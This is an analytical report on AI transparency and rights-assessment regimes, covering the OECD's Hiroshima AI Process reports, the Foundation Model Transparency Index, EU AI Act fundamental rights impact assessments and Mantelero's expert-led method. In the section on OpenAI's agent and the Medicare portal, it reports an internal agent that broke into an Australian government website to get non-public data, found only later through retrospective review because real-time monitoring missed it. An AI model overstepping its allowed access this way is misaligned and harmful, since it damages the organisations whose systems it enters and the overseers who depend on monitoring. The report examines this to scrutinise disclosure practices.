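OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises an analysis of the first 20 reports, from 2025. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that the number had risen to 24 by late November that year. The OECD now counts 25 in the first round. Of the 24, nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees, and three from organisations with fewer than ten. Participants included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and a preparatory school in South Korea.

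Meta, xAI and Mistral are not on Bogen and colleagues' list of participants. Neither are Chinese developers, whose models many Western companies use. Participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. This requirement appears to exclude China. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the questionnaire submitted a report.

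In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. According to OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI weren't on that list, although a company can submit a report without pledging first. The OECD's next analysis will include reports submitted by 1 September 2026.

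### What the first reports had in common

Many companies in the first round described red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They also described combining measurements with expert judgement, testing in secure environments and releasing systems in stages. Developers of the most capable models had set thresholds at which a model needs extra safeguards. Most companies told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or other technical labels. Companies commonly worked with universities and governments, and less often with civil society groups, which are more likely to know the people a system affects.

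Several participants found that completing the questionnaire clarified who was responsible for what and got their lawyers, engineers and executives talking to one another. The Dutch organisations noticed something similar when they discussed rights.

Outsiders have a harder time using the reports, because the companies often described different things. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 wrote about company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one mostly covered specific models. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers, while the others took a mixed or different approach. Reports ran from nine to 60 pages. Most didn't clearly separate current practices from plans. Few gave figures such as error rates, so a reader could learn that a company had a red team but not whether it was effective.

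The wording is partly to blame, because many questions take the form "Does your organization do X?", and a company can answer truthfully by saying that it does. Bogen and colleagues recommend more specific prompts, such as who decides in a high-risk situation and how independent the safety team is from the product team. They also want companies to identify which parts of a report an outsider has audited. They caution that too much detail could put off small companies, some of which already struggled. A firm that builds on another company's model may not know how the developer trained it, so it can't say much about data quality.

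Participants strongly objected to ranking the reports because they thought it would penalise honesty. The objection has some merit, since a company that admits its incident process is still a draft would rank below one that describes a similar draft as a "robust framework". But if nobody compares the reports, a company with strong practices gains little from publishing its own.

### Two answers to the same question

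The first question is how the company defines and classifies different types of risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered it on 15 April 2025.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answers that its models need safeguards before release if they reach a "High" level of dangerous capability, and before further development if they reach "Critical". OpenAI sorts other risks by type, such as compliance, security or reputation, and rates each by its likelihood and its potential impact on users, the public and the company. The rating determines whether the risk is acceptable, needs mitigation, or is unacceptable. The answer also lists eight areas of particular concern, including privacy, bias and human oversight.

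Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence, which refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's website. Most of its other answers do the same.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the answer contains | Two capability levels, three risk ratings, eight areas of concern | The name of a section on the company's website |
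| What a reader still can't tell from it | Where the thresholds are, who sets them, and which risks OpenAI has judged unacceptable | How Anthropic classified risks on the day it answered |
| Length of the whole report | 30 pages | 10 pages |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods have more in common than their answers suggest, and the difference between the answers does not show that OpenAI takes risk three times as seriously. Anthropic had already described its practices elsewhere, and a page that the company keeps up to date is more useful to a customer choosing a model today. That page, which appears to be Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, describes thresholds for catastrophic risks that trigger stronger security and restrictions on use.

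A linked page can change after a company submits its answers. Anthropic's page now mentions SB 53, a California AI safety law that the governor signed five months after Anthropic completed the questionnaire. Someone checking in 2026 whether the company had done what it described in April 2025 would be reading a later description. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies paste the text into the form, which would solve this with almost no effort.

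A welfare office could not learn from either answer whether the model is safe for summarising claimants' letters. OpenAI acknowledges this kind of limit in another answer, writing that "what is acceptable in one product setting may be high-risk in another". The office would have to do its own assessment. The developer could help most by providing test results for similar tasks, such as how often the model misreads letters by people writing in their second language.

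### Scores from outsiders

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a project led by researchers at Stanford University. The researchers, rather than the companies, check what each developer discloses against 100 fixed indicators and give a point for each one it satisfies. This produces the kind of ranking that the OECD's participants objected to, and it can include companies that never filled in the OECD's form.

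In the third edition, from December 2025, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added new companies, which explains part of the fall. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing they used, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. That last gap is especially unfortunate because developers lack information about actual use when they assess a new model.

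The researchers have warned since the first edition that a transparent company isn't necessarily a responsible one, and that yes-or-no scoring loses detail. A developer could be transparent about a bad practice, such as waiting three months before reporting incidents. The index is a better guide than the OECD's reports to who discloses what, but neither measures harm.

Multiple-choice questions can also make a company give a definite answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers whether a written policy requires them to notify outside authorities when a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. The options were no policy, notifying a regulator, notifying a regulator and the public, or "other". It is much harder to give a vague answer to this question than in the OECD's text boxes, but the question covers only dangerous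 results in safety testing.

### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then hacked the Medicare website and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the Australians that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

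OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it.

The OECD's questionnaire has three questions on handling incidents and sharing information about them, and OpenAI answered all three. It wrote that it logs and investigates significant incidents, follows "coordinated disclosure practices" for vulnerabilities, and tells partners, customers or researchers about incidents "when appropriate". It also said that it makes regulatory disclosures where the law requires them and publishes information about some incidents with a broader impact. In each case, it said, it decides how much to disclose by "balancing transparency with security and confidentiality obligations".

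It is hard to show that OpenAI broke any of the commitments in its answer. It investigated and reported a vulnerability to the organisation concerned. The answer sets no deadline and doesn't cover what OpenAI would do if its own model broke into somebody else's computer. But the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing that it "should have handled our response better". A week later it conceded to Australian lawmakers that it had botched the handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

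OpenAI's answer on monitoring looks worse in hindsight. The company wrote that it monitors advanced agents in real time, through systems that "track and enforce safe behavior", but it seems to have found this breach only by going back through old runs. The claim may have been accurate for the agents that customers used in April 2025. The breach came 14 months later, during internal training and evaluation, and readers couldn't tell whether the monitoring covered that. OpenAI's answer on secure testing has a similar gap. It describes restricting access to authorised people and preventing leaks, but doesn't mention stopping the model itself from reaching outsiders.

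Better questions could have exposed some of this, such as "Does your real-time monitoring cover agents in training?" or "If your model enters another organisation's system without permission, how many days do you have to tell them?" Readers would have noticed if a developer answered the second question without giving a number.

A deadline wouldn't have ensured that the warning reached the right people, though. OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and then spent several days confirming the vulnerability. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The government was responsible for part of that delay, but someone who knew how it handles cyber incidents would probably have telephoned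 the coordinator as well.

Outsiders can make this comparison only because the answers are public, as with Canada's visa assessment. The OECD can delist a company whose conduct doesn't match its submission, but the phrase "when appropriate" leaves it very little to enforce. If the answer gave a number of days, the OECD could check whether the company had kept to it.

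## The European Union's questionnaire on fundamental rights

The OECD's questionnaire is voluntary and covers developers' practices in general. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, will require some organisations that use AI to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) of a particular system in the setting where they plan to use it. The welfare office would have to do one for its fraud model, and it could ask its own caseworkers what happens when an inspection opens.

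The duty begins on 2 December 2027. Deployers will have to use an official questionnaire, which the European Commission published in draft on 16 November 2026.

### Who needs an assessment

The Act treats AI as high-risk in certain areas, including education, employment, policing, asylum and public benefits. *Article 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires public bodies and private organisations that provide public services to carry out a FRIA in every high-risk area on the Act's list except critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. It also requires one from any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

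A supermarket chain that uses AI to sort job applicants doesn't have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights under Article 27 of the AI Act, even though the Act treats the system as high-risk. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer group CECU, criticises this limited scope and what it calls "minimal procedural safeguards".

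Some simpler systems may fall outside the Act. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), warns that the Act's definition of AI could be read as excluding logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Lenders have long used it to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. A bank using logistic regression might therefore need no FRIA while a bank using a newer model did, even if both refused the same people.

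A provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. FRA gives the example of software that assesses an asylum seeker's language to help identify their country of origin. This may count as preparation for the asylum decision, but if the software is wrong and no official corrects it, the person could lose the chance of asylum. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so providers of credit-scoring systems shouldn't be able to use it.

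### What the assessment must contain

A FRIA has six elements:

1. The process in which the deployer will use the system.
2. How long and how often the deployer will use it.
3. The people and groups it is likely to affect in that context.
4. The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information that the provider has to supply.
5. How people will oversee the system.
6. What the deployer will do if the harm happens, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain.

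The six items in Article 27 don't include whether the deployer should use AI for the task at all. The article also doesn't list the rights to consider, so a deployer could describe several harms without noticing which rights they affect.

The deployer has to report the results by sending the completed questionnaire to its market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. For a bank, this is usually the financial supervisor. The deployer doesn't need the authority's approval to go ahead.

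The rest of the article, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, limits the work involved. The duty applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer updates the information if it considers that something has changed. In "similar cases", the deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This could avoid a lot of repetition, but a provider's assessment may contain little about a particular office or town, and the deployer has to judge whether two cases are similar.

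These duties were supposed to begin in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original date, postponed them by 16 months, according to *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*, a page by the vendor AiActs. Banks welcomed the delay, Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Their view was reasonable, because they would otherwise have had to start before there was even a draft of the official questionnaire.

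### The draft questionnaire

The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from FRA. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the draft is structured around the six elements, with questions to guide deployers through each. An explanatory notice covers which deployers need a FRIA, when they should do one, and how their duties relate to the provider's. After adopting the final version, the Commission will also put it online as an automated tool.

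Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office is also recruiting deployers to try it on one of their own systems, and has asked them to volunteer by 4 December 2026. If too many volunteer, it will choose a group balanced by country, field, and deployer type and size.

Testing the questionnaire on real systems should show which questions people can't understand or answer. It won't show which harms the questionnaire misses unless somebody assesses the same systems independently. The AI Office could have a rights lawyer and a few affected people examine a handful of the systems without seeing the deployers' answers, then compare the harms they find with those the deployers listed.

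The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published an earlier questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. It was a voluntary self-assessment covering seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. The group told users to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights first, but offered only a few sample questions on subjects such as discrimination and children's rights. An organisation that didn't know how to assess those effects would have been stuck before reaching the main list.

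Deployers who don't want to wait for the final version have other options. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives advice to researchers with EU funding. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free tool from Catalonia's data protection authority that scores the effect on each right.

### Assessing a credit score

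Suppose a savings bank buys a model that scores applicants for personal loans. An employee could cover all six elements in an afternoon with true answers like those in the second column.

| Element | A quick answer | What the bank would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The model scores each applicant and a loan officer decides | Whether officers ever approve someone with a low score |
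| Time and frequency | At each application, for three years | Whether another department will use the scores to cut existing customers' overdrafts |
| People affected | Adults who apply for a loan | Who gets a low score for reasons other than missed payments |
| Risks of harm | Some people who would have repaid don't get a loan | What those people do instead |
| Human oversight | A trained officer reviews every refusal | How long a review takes and how often it changes the result |
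| Response to harm | Customers can complain | Whether refused applicants know that the bank used a score |

The bank could find out much of this from its own records and staff, but the elements on people and harms are harder to work out. For example, a woman's mortgage and credit cards were in her husband's name for 15 years. After they divorce, she applies for a loan to pay the deposit on a flat. The model gives her a low score because she has hardly borrowed in her own name, although she has never missed a payment.

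The provider's documentation may not reveal the problem. Suppose it lists the same rate of wrongful refusals, 5%, for creditworthy men and creditworthy women. Among 1,000 creditworthy women, the model would wrongly refuse 50. If 50 of the 1,000 have recently divorced and the model refuses half of them, they account for 25 of the wrongful refusals. The other 25 are spread among the remaining 950 women, a rate of 2.6%. The model is then about 19 times as likely to wrongly refuse a recently divorced woman as another woman, even though the rates for men and women are equal.

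To discover this, somebody has to consider divorced applicants as a group. The bank also has to know which applicants are divorced, which may mean collecting more personal data. And it can't tell which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, because they never got a loan. It would have to lend to some applicants with low scores and see whether they repaid, or find another lender's data on similar people.

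A good question would be "Who has a short credit history for reasons unrelated to repaying debts?" A debt adviser could answer it easily, and a bank employee might too, after some thought. But the question would be useless to a school that uses AI to mark exams, and the same official questionnaire has to work for both banks and schools. The Commission could partly solve this problem by providing examples for each field, much as the audio-streaming company developed its own list of harms.

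The bank also has to connect these harms to rights. It would probably think of data protection and non-discrimination without help. A lawyer might add the freedom to run a business, if the applicant is a self-employed plumber who needs a van. The lawyer might also add the right to an effective remedy, since applicants can't easily dispute a score they don't know exists.

Filling some of the gaps doesn't require a lawyer. In *The FRIA is coming*, an October 2026 article, the AI governance specialist Kumar reports that teams can usually describe their model, its supplier and its purpose, but are much less certain what it can access once they connect it to the organisation's other systems. If the bank's model could read customers' emails, a message about an illness might affect a loan decision. Any form could easily include the question "Which of our other systems can it read?", and the IT department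 should be able to answer it.

### What organisations were already assessing

FRA studied whether the organisations that build and use high-risk AI were already considering rights. It interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* reports 38 interviews in total. The study covered AI used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, for tasks such as screening job applications and deciding who is eligible for a disability pension. FRA also held a few focus groups and interviews with people whose rights such systems could affect.

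None of the providers or deployers in the study assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, though some also checked for bias. FRA (2025) reports in its press release that providers of tools to assess children's reading often hadn't considered the right to education. A tool that underestimated a child's reading ability could keep her on books that were too easy for months, and checks for data protection and bias could miss the problem.

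Many providers relied on human oversight to prevent harm. FRA doesn't consider this enough by itself, and neither did the judges in the South Wales case. The providers' other measures varied a lot, and there was little proof that they worked.

People also disagreed about whether a given system was high-risk. This matters because a system that its provider has classified as low-risk does not need a FRIA. At the time of the report, a provider that used the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks had to register its decision in an EU database, which should at least let the authorities look for misuse.

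With so few interviews, the study can't show how common these gaps are across Europe. It didn't cover credit or insurance, so banks may do better or worse. It took place just after the EU adopted the Act, when many interviewees were still waiting for guidance, so it gives a fair picture of what organisations did without a questionnaire but no evidence of how well they would do with one. FRA researcher van der Have says in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* that awareness of rights had improved somewhat since FRA's research in 2020. Several interviewees were optimistic about the Act, including one provider of an education system who thought it would make everybody "pull their socks up and do it properly".

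FRA recommends independent oversight by bodies with enough money, staff and knowledge of rights. To help organisations assess themselves, it also recommends questionnaires, training and guidance with examples. The reading tools help explain why. Their providers were already assessing some risks, and many of them could probably have said something sensible about the right to education if anyone had brought it up. A form with a list of rights and an example from a school would be an easy way to bring it up.

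Van der Have outlines an effective assessment that starts with the system and its purpose, then covers the people it could affect, and then the rights at risk and how to protect them. These steps are close to Article 27, but the final step, judging whether using the system is necessary and proportionate, is not among the article's six elements.

### What the Commission's critics want

ENNHRI, a network of almost 50 national human rights institutions across Europe, made ten recommendations to the Commission before the draft came out. It wants that missing judgement to be the main purpose of a FRIA. A deployer would start with what the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, calls "zero questions". These cover whether AI is the most suitable solution, whether the deployer considered alternatives without automation, and what would happen if it didn't use the system.

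ENNHRI cites a Dutch case to show that such an assessment can stop a project. An IAMA, the Dutch rights discussion, concluded that Rotterdam shouldn't use a fraud detection system, because of doubts about whether the system could be transparent and legal enough. One case shows that this can happen, but not how often. Questions about alternatives would fit easily under the first element, on the deployer's process, and small organisations could answer them.

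ENNHRI also makes a more expensive demand, that whoever carries out a FRIA should know about fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. It accepts that one person may be enough for a simple system, but would ideally have a mixed team for a complex one. It worries that organisations will hand the job to their data protection officer, who already does the DPIA. Article 27 makes this tempting because it lets a FRIA build on a DPIA that already covers some of the same ground. FRA's interviews suggest that the worry is justified, because organisations already assessed data protection but missed most other rights.

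The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights make a similar argument in ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025). They call the temptation to reduce a FRIA to a checklist "inherently dangerous", and want the assessment to influence the decision to use a system rather than justify it afterwards. Their guide has five phases and includes its own questionnaire, so they clearly don't object to forms themselves, only to filling them in without discussion.

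The Commission has good reason to emphasise simple compliance. A town with 8,000 residents may have no lawyer who knows about AI. AiActs puts the cost of a legal audit under the Act at €10,000 to €50,000. The company sells a cheaper alternative, so it benefits from making lawyers look expensive, and such an audit covers more than a FRIA. But even a fraction of that cost would be a lot for a small town that wants one modest system. If the questionnaire is too hard to complete, the town may copy another town's answers or keep its current way of making decisions, which nobody assesses.

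Sharing experts would make the requirement more affordable. If 30 savings banks buy the same credit model, their association could pay a discrimination lawyer and a debt adviser to write one thorough assessment. Each bank would then add its own facts, such as how its officers review refusals and which other departments see the scores. The rule on similar cases seems to allow this. The authority would have to watch for banks that submit the shared text unchanged, which it could easily spot by comparing submissions.

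Consultation is optional under the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's introductory text, suggests only that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. ENNHRI considers their involvement essential and wants deployers to repeat it throughout a system's life. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* offers a participatory process based on the same recital.

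Making consultation compulsory for every FRIA would probably lead to many rushed meetings. It would be more practical to require deployers to record whom they consulted, what those people objected to and what changed as a result, or to explain why they consulted nobody. The Commission could add this to the questionnaire in a few lines, and the authority would at least be able to see which deployers had consulted nobody.

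### Who gets to read the answers

ENNHRI also wants deployers to publish their findings in a public register, because people can't challenge what a system did to them if they can't find out about it. Where trade secrets or security are a concern, it wants deployers to publish as full a version as possible. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing and asylum. A bank has no such duty, so a refused applicant would normally have no way to read its FRIA.

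Human rights bodies may be able to read it for her. The Act lets each country designate authorities that protect fundamental rights, and these authorities can demand documents about high-risk systems and ask for tests. By ENNHRI's count, at least 15 countries have given this role to their human rights institution. A financial supervisor may know little about discrimination, and these institutions partly make up for that, but they first have to suspect that something is wrong.

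An authority with hundreds of completed questionnaires could also notice harms that no single deployer can. One bank's mistake about the divorced woman matters less if another bank will lend to her. If most banks in the region have bought the same model, they will probably all refuse her, and each will have recorded only one refusal. ENNHRI wants FRIAs to cover such collective harms, but a bank may not know which models its competitors use. If every bank uses the same form, the authority could find out by sorting the submissions by supplier.

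*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), an early report on the draft, summarises it without judging it. Two of ENNHRI's recommendations have been partly met. The public can comment on the questionnaire, although only after the AI Office has drafted it, and it comes with an explanatory notice. The Commission's announcement doesn't mention any requirement for deployers to have expertise in rights, consult the people affected or publish their answers, so the comments due by 15 January are likely to focus on these points.

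## Assessment led by experts, with the people affected

Mantelero, the legal scholar who criticised Canada's single score, thinks a rights assessment depends mainly on the expertise of the people who do it. He accepts questionnaires for scoping, the early stage when a team describes the system and the people and rights it could affect. He objects to relying on them for the rest, because a questionnaire alone can't capture the context in which people will use a system.

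The same AI system can get different assessment results depending on where it is used and with what equipment. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI video surveillance, which may be proportionate in an area with a lot of crime but not in one without. A cancer detection tool can miss tumours because a hospital's scanner produces poor images, and the tool's developer may never find out.

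### What an expert can do that a list can't

Mantelero believes experts reduce three problems with questionnaires: the choice of questions may be biased, respondents tend to confirm what they already believe, and respondents may have incomplete information.

At the welfare office, a privacy lawyer might write a dozen questions about personal data and none about rent, a project manager might keep assuming that an inspection is only a short visit, and a team without a caseworker wouldn't know that payments stop. A welfare lawyer wouldn't know this office's routine either, but might have seen other offices suspend payments and would ask whether this one does.

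Experts also choose their questions, form opinions early and miss things. Their advantage over a form is that they can change the next question after a surprising answer, ask for the records, or phone somebody. A form can include follow-up questions, but only for answers its author predicted.

Mantelero also argues that a standard list of questions matters only if laypeople do the assessment. This seems too strong, since the surgical checklist seems to have helped experts. A rights lawyer can forget to consider a right, just as a surgeon can forget to give an antibiotic. The argument still gives the Commission a good reason to write a questionnaire, since many who have to complete a FRIA will be laypeople.

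### Four ratings for each right

Mantelero led the development of his method's Catalan version with APDCAT, Catalonia's data protection authority, and a group of data protection officers, who oversee how their organisations handle personal data. The method begins with 20 scoping questions about the system, the rights and laws involved, existing safeguards, and the people to consult. Teams should add their own questions. If the answers clearly show no risk of harm, the assessment can end there. Otherwise, the team takes each right separately:

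1. It rates how probable the harm is and how many of the people exposed to the system it could reach. Together, these give the likelihood.
2. It rates how grave the harm would be and how much effort it would take to overcome. Together, these give the severity.
3. It combines likelihood and severity on a grid to get the overall risk to that right.
4. It chooses measures to prevent or reduce the harm, then rates the right again to see how much risk remains.
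5. It monitors the system in use, and repeats the assessment if the technology or the setting changes.

Every rating is low, medium, high or very high. The table gives the two ends of each scale.

| Rating | Low | Very high |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Harm is unlikely | Harm is very likely |
| Exposure | Few of the people in question | Almost all of them |
| Gravity | Minor harm to people's rights | Serious or even irreversible harm |
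| Effort to overcome | Easy, such as spending time correcting a record | Impossible, as with death or lasting illness |

In an interview with APDCAT, Mantelero said he chose four levels because people given three or five tend to pick the middle one.

The team never combines the results for different rights. Mantelero objects to Canada's total score because protecting one right doesn't compensate anyone for harm to another. A team can still decide that a benefit to one right justifies some harm to another, but only after rating the rights separately, so readers can see which harms it accepted.

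### Predicting which students will drop out

Mantelero and colleagues tried the method on systems for education, employment and cancer treatment, and on a social care voice assistant for older people. The system for education was a planned platform to predict which university students would drop out, so that tutors could help them. It would use records of earlier students, information from each student's school and enrolment, their marks, and circumstances such as having a job or a scholarship.

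The team identified four rights at risk. The system could misjudge students whose circumstances its data didn't cover, which the team treated as a matter of human dignity. It would also monitor students constantly and create profiles that might be wrong, and it could repeat past discrimination.

| Right | Probability and exposure | Likelihood | Gravity and effort | Severity | Overall risk | After measures |
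|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | High, low | Medium | Medium, medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Private and family life | High, very high | Very high | Low, low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Data protection | Medium, very high | High | Medium, medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Non-discrimination | Medium, very high | High | Medium, medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

For example, in the row on private life, the team rated the likelihood very high because an effect on privacy was highly probable and would reach every student. They rated the severity low because universities already use this kind of information for teaching and staff have a duty to protect students' rights. Together, these ratings gave a medium risk. Restricting access to the profiles reduced the likelihood from very high to high, but the overall risk stayed medium.

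Even with a four-level scale, everything was rated "medium", at least before mitigation. The separate ratings are more useful than the overall one because they show that privacy and discrimination got the same result for different reasons.

The discussion also changed the design, which is better evidence for the method than the ratings. The original plan included dashboards showing each student's risk as green, yellow or red. The team decided that only tutors should see individual predictions. Teachers would see figures for the whole class, so that they wouldn't unconsciously stigmatise students who were doing badly. The team also noticed that the system ignored events such as the death of a close relative, and recommended that staff take these into account for each student.

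Students lost access to their own predictions because a red label could cause stress. The reason was considerate, but the change also kept students from pointing out wrong predictions. The team listed students as the affected group, and families and teachers as others to involve, but recorded no consultation with any of them. Some students might have preferred to see the reasons for a prediction without the colour.

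The team's treatment of the right to education is also questionable. They decided it wasn't at risk because the system didn't restrict access to education, but a wrong prediction could still lead a tutor to steer a capable student towards an easier course. Mantelero and colleagues also cite the platform's benefits for the right to education as a reason to accept some effect on privacy, so the assessment included those benefits but not this risk. A longer list of rights wouldn't have helped, since education was already on it, but another expert or a student who had once received bad advice might have noticed the risk.

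### The same cancer tool in different hospitals

The cancer case is the best argument for judging each setting separately. The tool would use medical images to predict how patients respond to treatment. Its developers were training it on data from 5,000 patients in ten European countries and planned to test it in hospitals on other continents.

The team rated the gravity of a wrong prediction very high everywhere, since it could lead to useless or harmful treatment. The other ratings depended on where the patient was and whether doctors could correct the mistake at a later check-up. These were the overall risks to health:

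| Patients | Follow-up can correct the mistake | Follow-up can't correct it |
|---|---|---|
| In Europe | High | Very high |
| Outside Europe | Very high | Very high |

The team also rated the risk of discrimination very high, because differences between ethnic groups could make the tool less accurate for patients unlike those in its training data. It proposed adding data from under-represented groups and telling doctors what kinds of errors to expect.

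The question "Who is missing from the training data?" would have exposed part of this problem, and most people could have answered it. The columns in the table depended more on medical knowledge, because somebody had to know which cancers progress so quickly that the next check-up would be too late.

The team rated the risk again before the new data existed, so the lower rating was a forecast. The people who assessed the student platform also found the second rating one of the hardest parts, because they had to imagine how safeguards would work before anyone had tried them. Testing the retrained model on patients from each region would be a better basis for the final rating.

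### Different answers from the same method

Exposure is ambiguous in these two cases because it depends on whom the team counts. For the student platform, the team counted all the students. Few of them had circumstances that the data missed, so the team rated exposure low, which reduced a high probability of harm to a medium likelihood. For discrimination by the cancer tool, the team counted only patients from the ethnic group in question. Everyone in that group could be affected, so exposure and likelihood were both very high.

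Both approaches are reasonable, but the first can hide severe harm to a small group. If a bank's model wrongly refuses half of all recently divorced women, exposure is low across all applicants but much higher among those women. It would be safer to rate exposure within the affected group and record the group's size separately.

The edition published by Croatia's data protection authority has smaller inconsistencies. A medium likelihood and a low severity give a low risk in the student case but a medium risk in the cancer case, which may just be a slip or a translation error. One scoping question is about the most important legal decisions on the rights at stake. Both expert-led teams answered "not applicable", even though the method relies on case law to judge how serious a harm is.

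No second team rated the same systems independently, so the cases don't measure how often experts would agree. Experts could easily interpret words like "serious" differently. APDCAT could test agreement with little effort by giving several trained officers the same system description and comparing their ratings before they discuss them.

### When the assessor works for the company

The employment case came from CaixaBank, a Spanish bank. Its tool predicted how suitable each employee was for a vacancy, including employees who hadn't applied, and human resources staff made the decision. The bank's own lawyers, data specialists and security staff evaluated the tool. They rated the risk as low for every right they considered: data protection, non-discrimination and gender equality, and workers' right to information and consultation.

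They may well have been right. The bank's procedures for developing AI included 144 controls from the Spanish data protection agency's guide, and the tool used only information about employees' work and the vacancy. But the published assessment supports the low probability of discrimination by citing the bank's check for bias without giving any results, so an employee who suspected the tool of favouring men would have nothing to examine.

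The bank also counted its existing safeguards in the first rating. It therefore listed no further measures for two of the three entries, and it published no second rating. Readers can't tell how much risk there would be if somebody dropped the bias checks. Rating the system first without safeguards and then with them would show how much they reduce the risk.

One of the scoping questions asks which outsiders, such as civil society groups or independent experts, should take part. The bank answered by listing its own departments. It informed workers' representatives about the system, its logic and its consequences, but they could also have helped to judge the harm. The assessors recognised that a wrong result might come to light only after someone else had the job, and they rated the effort to correct it as high. A union representative might have known how often such decisions are reversed.

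In his interview with APDCAT, Mantelero highlighted this case because its results were "quite positive". The case is a reasonable choice for showing that careful design can reduce risk. But it is weak evidence that the method can find problems a company would rather not see, because everyone who rated the system had a stake in the result.

Hiring outside assessors wouldn't fully solve this, because they would still want the company's next contract. A regulator could choose the assessor and charge the company a fee, so the assessor wouldn't have to please the company to get more work. This would be slower, and the regulator would need enough assessors to choose from.

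### Turning the method into software

APDCAT released free software for the method on 7 October 2026. According to Rijo, the user describes the system, selects the rights it could affect, enters four ratings for each, and adds safeguards. The software then recalculates the remaining risk and produces a report. It runs on the user's own computer, so an organisation can enter confidential details without sending them to anyone.

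Software should prevent some mistakes, such as giving different results for the same combination of ratings. It also makes the method available to a small town that can't afford a consultant. But somebody who knows nothing about the affected people can choose "low" four times for every right and still get a tidy report. Used that way, the method is a scored form again, though it doesn't produce a single total as Canada's does. APDCAT warns that the results "depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization".

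The method always included a form, but in the Catalan cases the expertise came from the discussions around it. A specialist within the organisation, usually the data protection officer, did a first analysis. An expert in rights assessments questioned it, people from the other participating organisations discussed it, and the organisation then revised it. Software can't replace those discussions, but it could support them, for instance by hiding two people's ratings from each other until both have finished, then showing them where they disagree.

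A separate template, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, APDCAT's network of data protection officers, combines the rights assessment with a DPIA. It opens with yes-or-no boxes, including one for whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results, which may be the hardest question in the assessment. The template returns to necessity and proportionality later, but a team that has already ticked "no" has less reason to reconsider.

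The template has 64 pages, of which 40 cover data protection and five cover fundamental rights. Page counts exaggerate the difference, because a team uses the same short tables for every right. Still, the imbalance is awkward for a method intended to correct a bias towards data protection. A DPIA is already supposed to cover risks to people's other rights, but Mantelero and colleagues observe that organisations often assess those risks badly.

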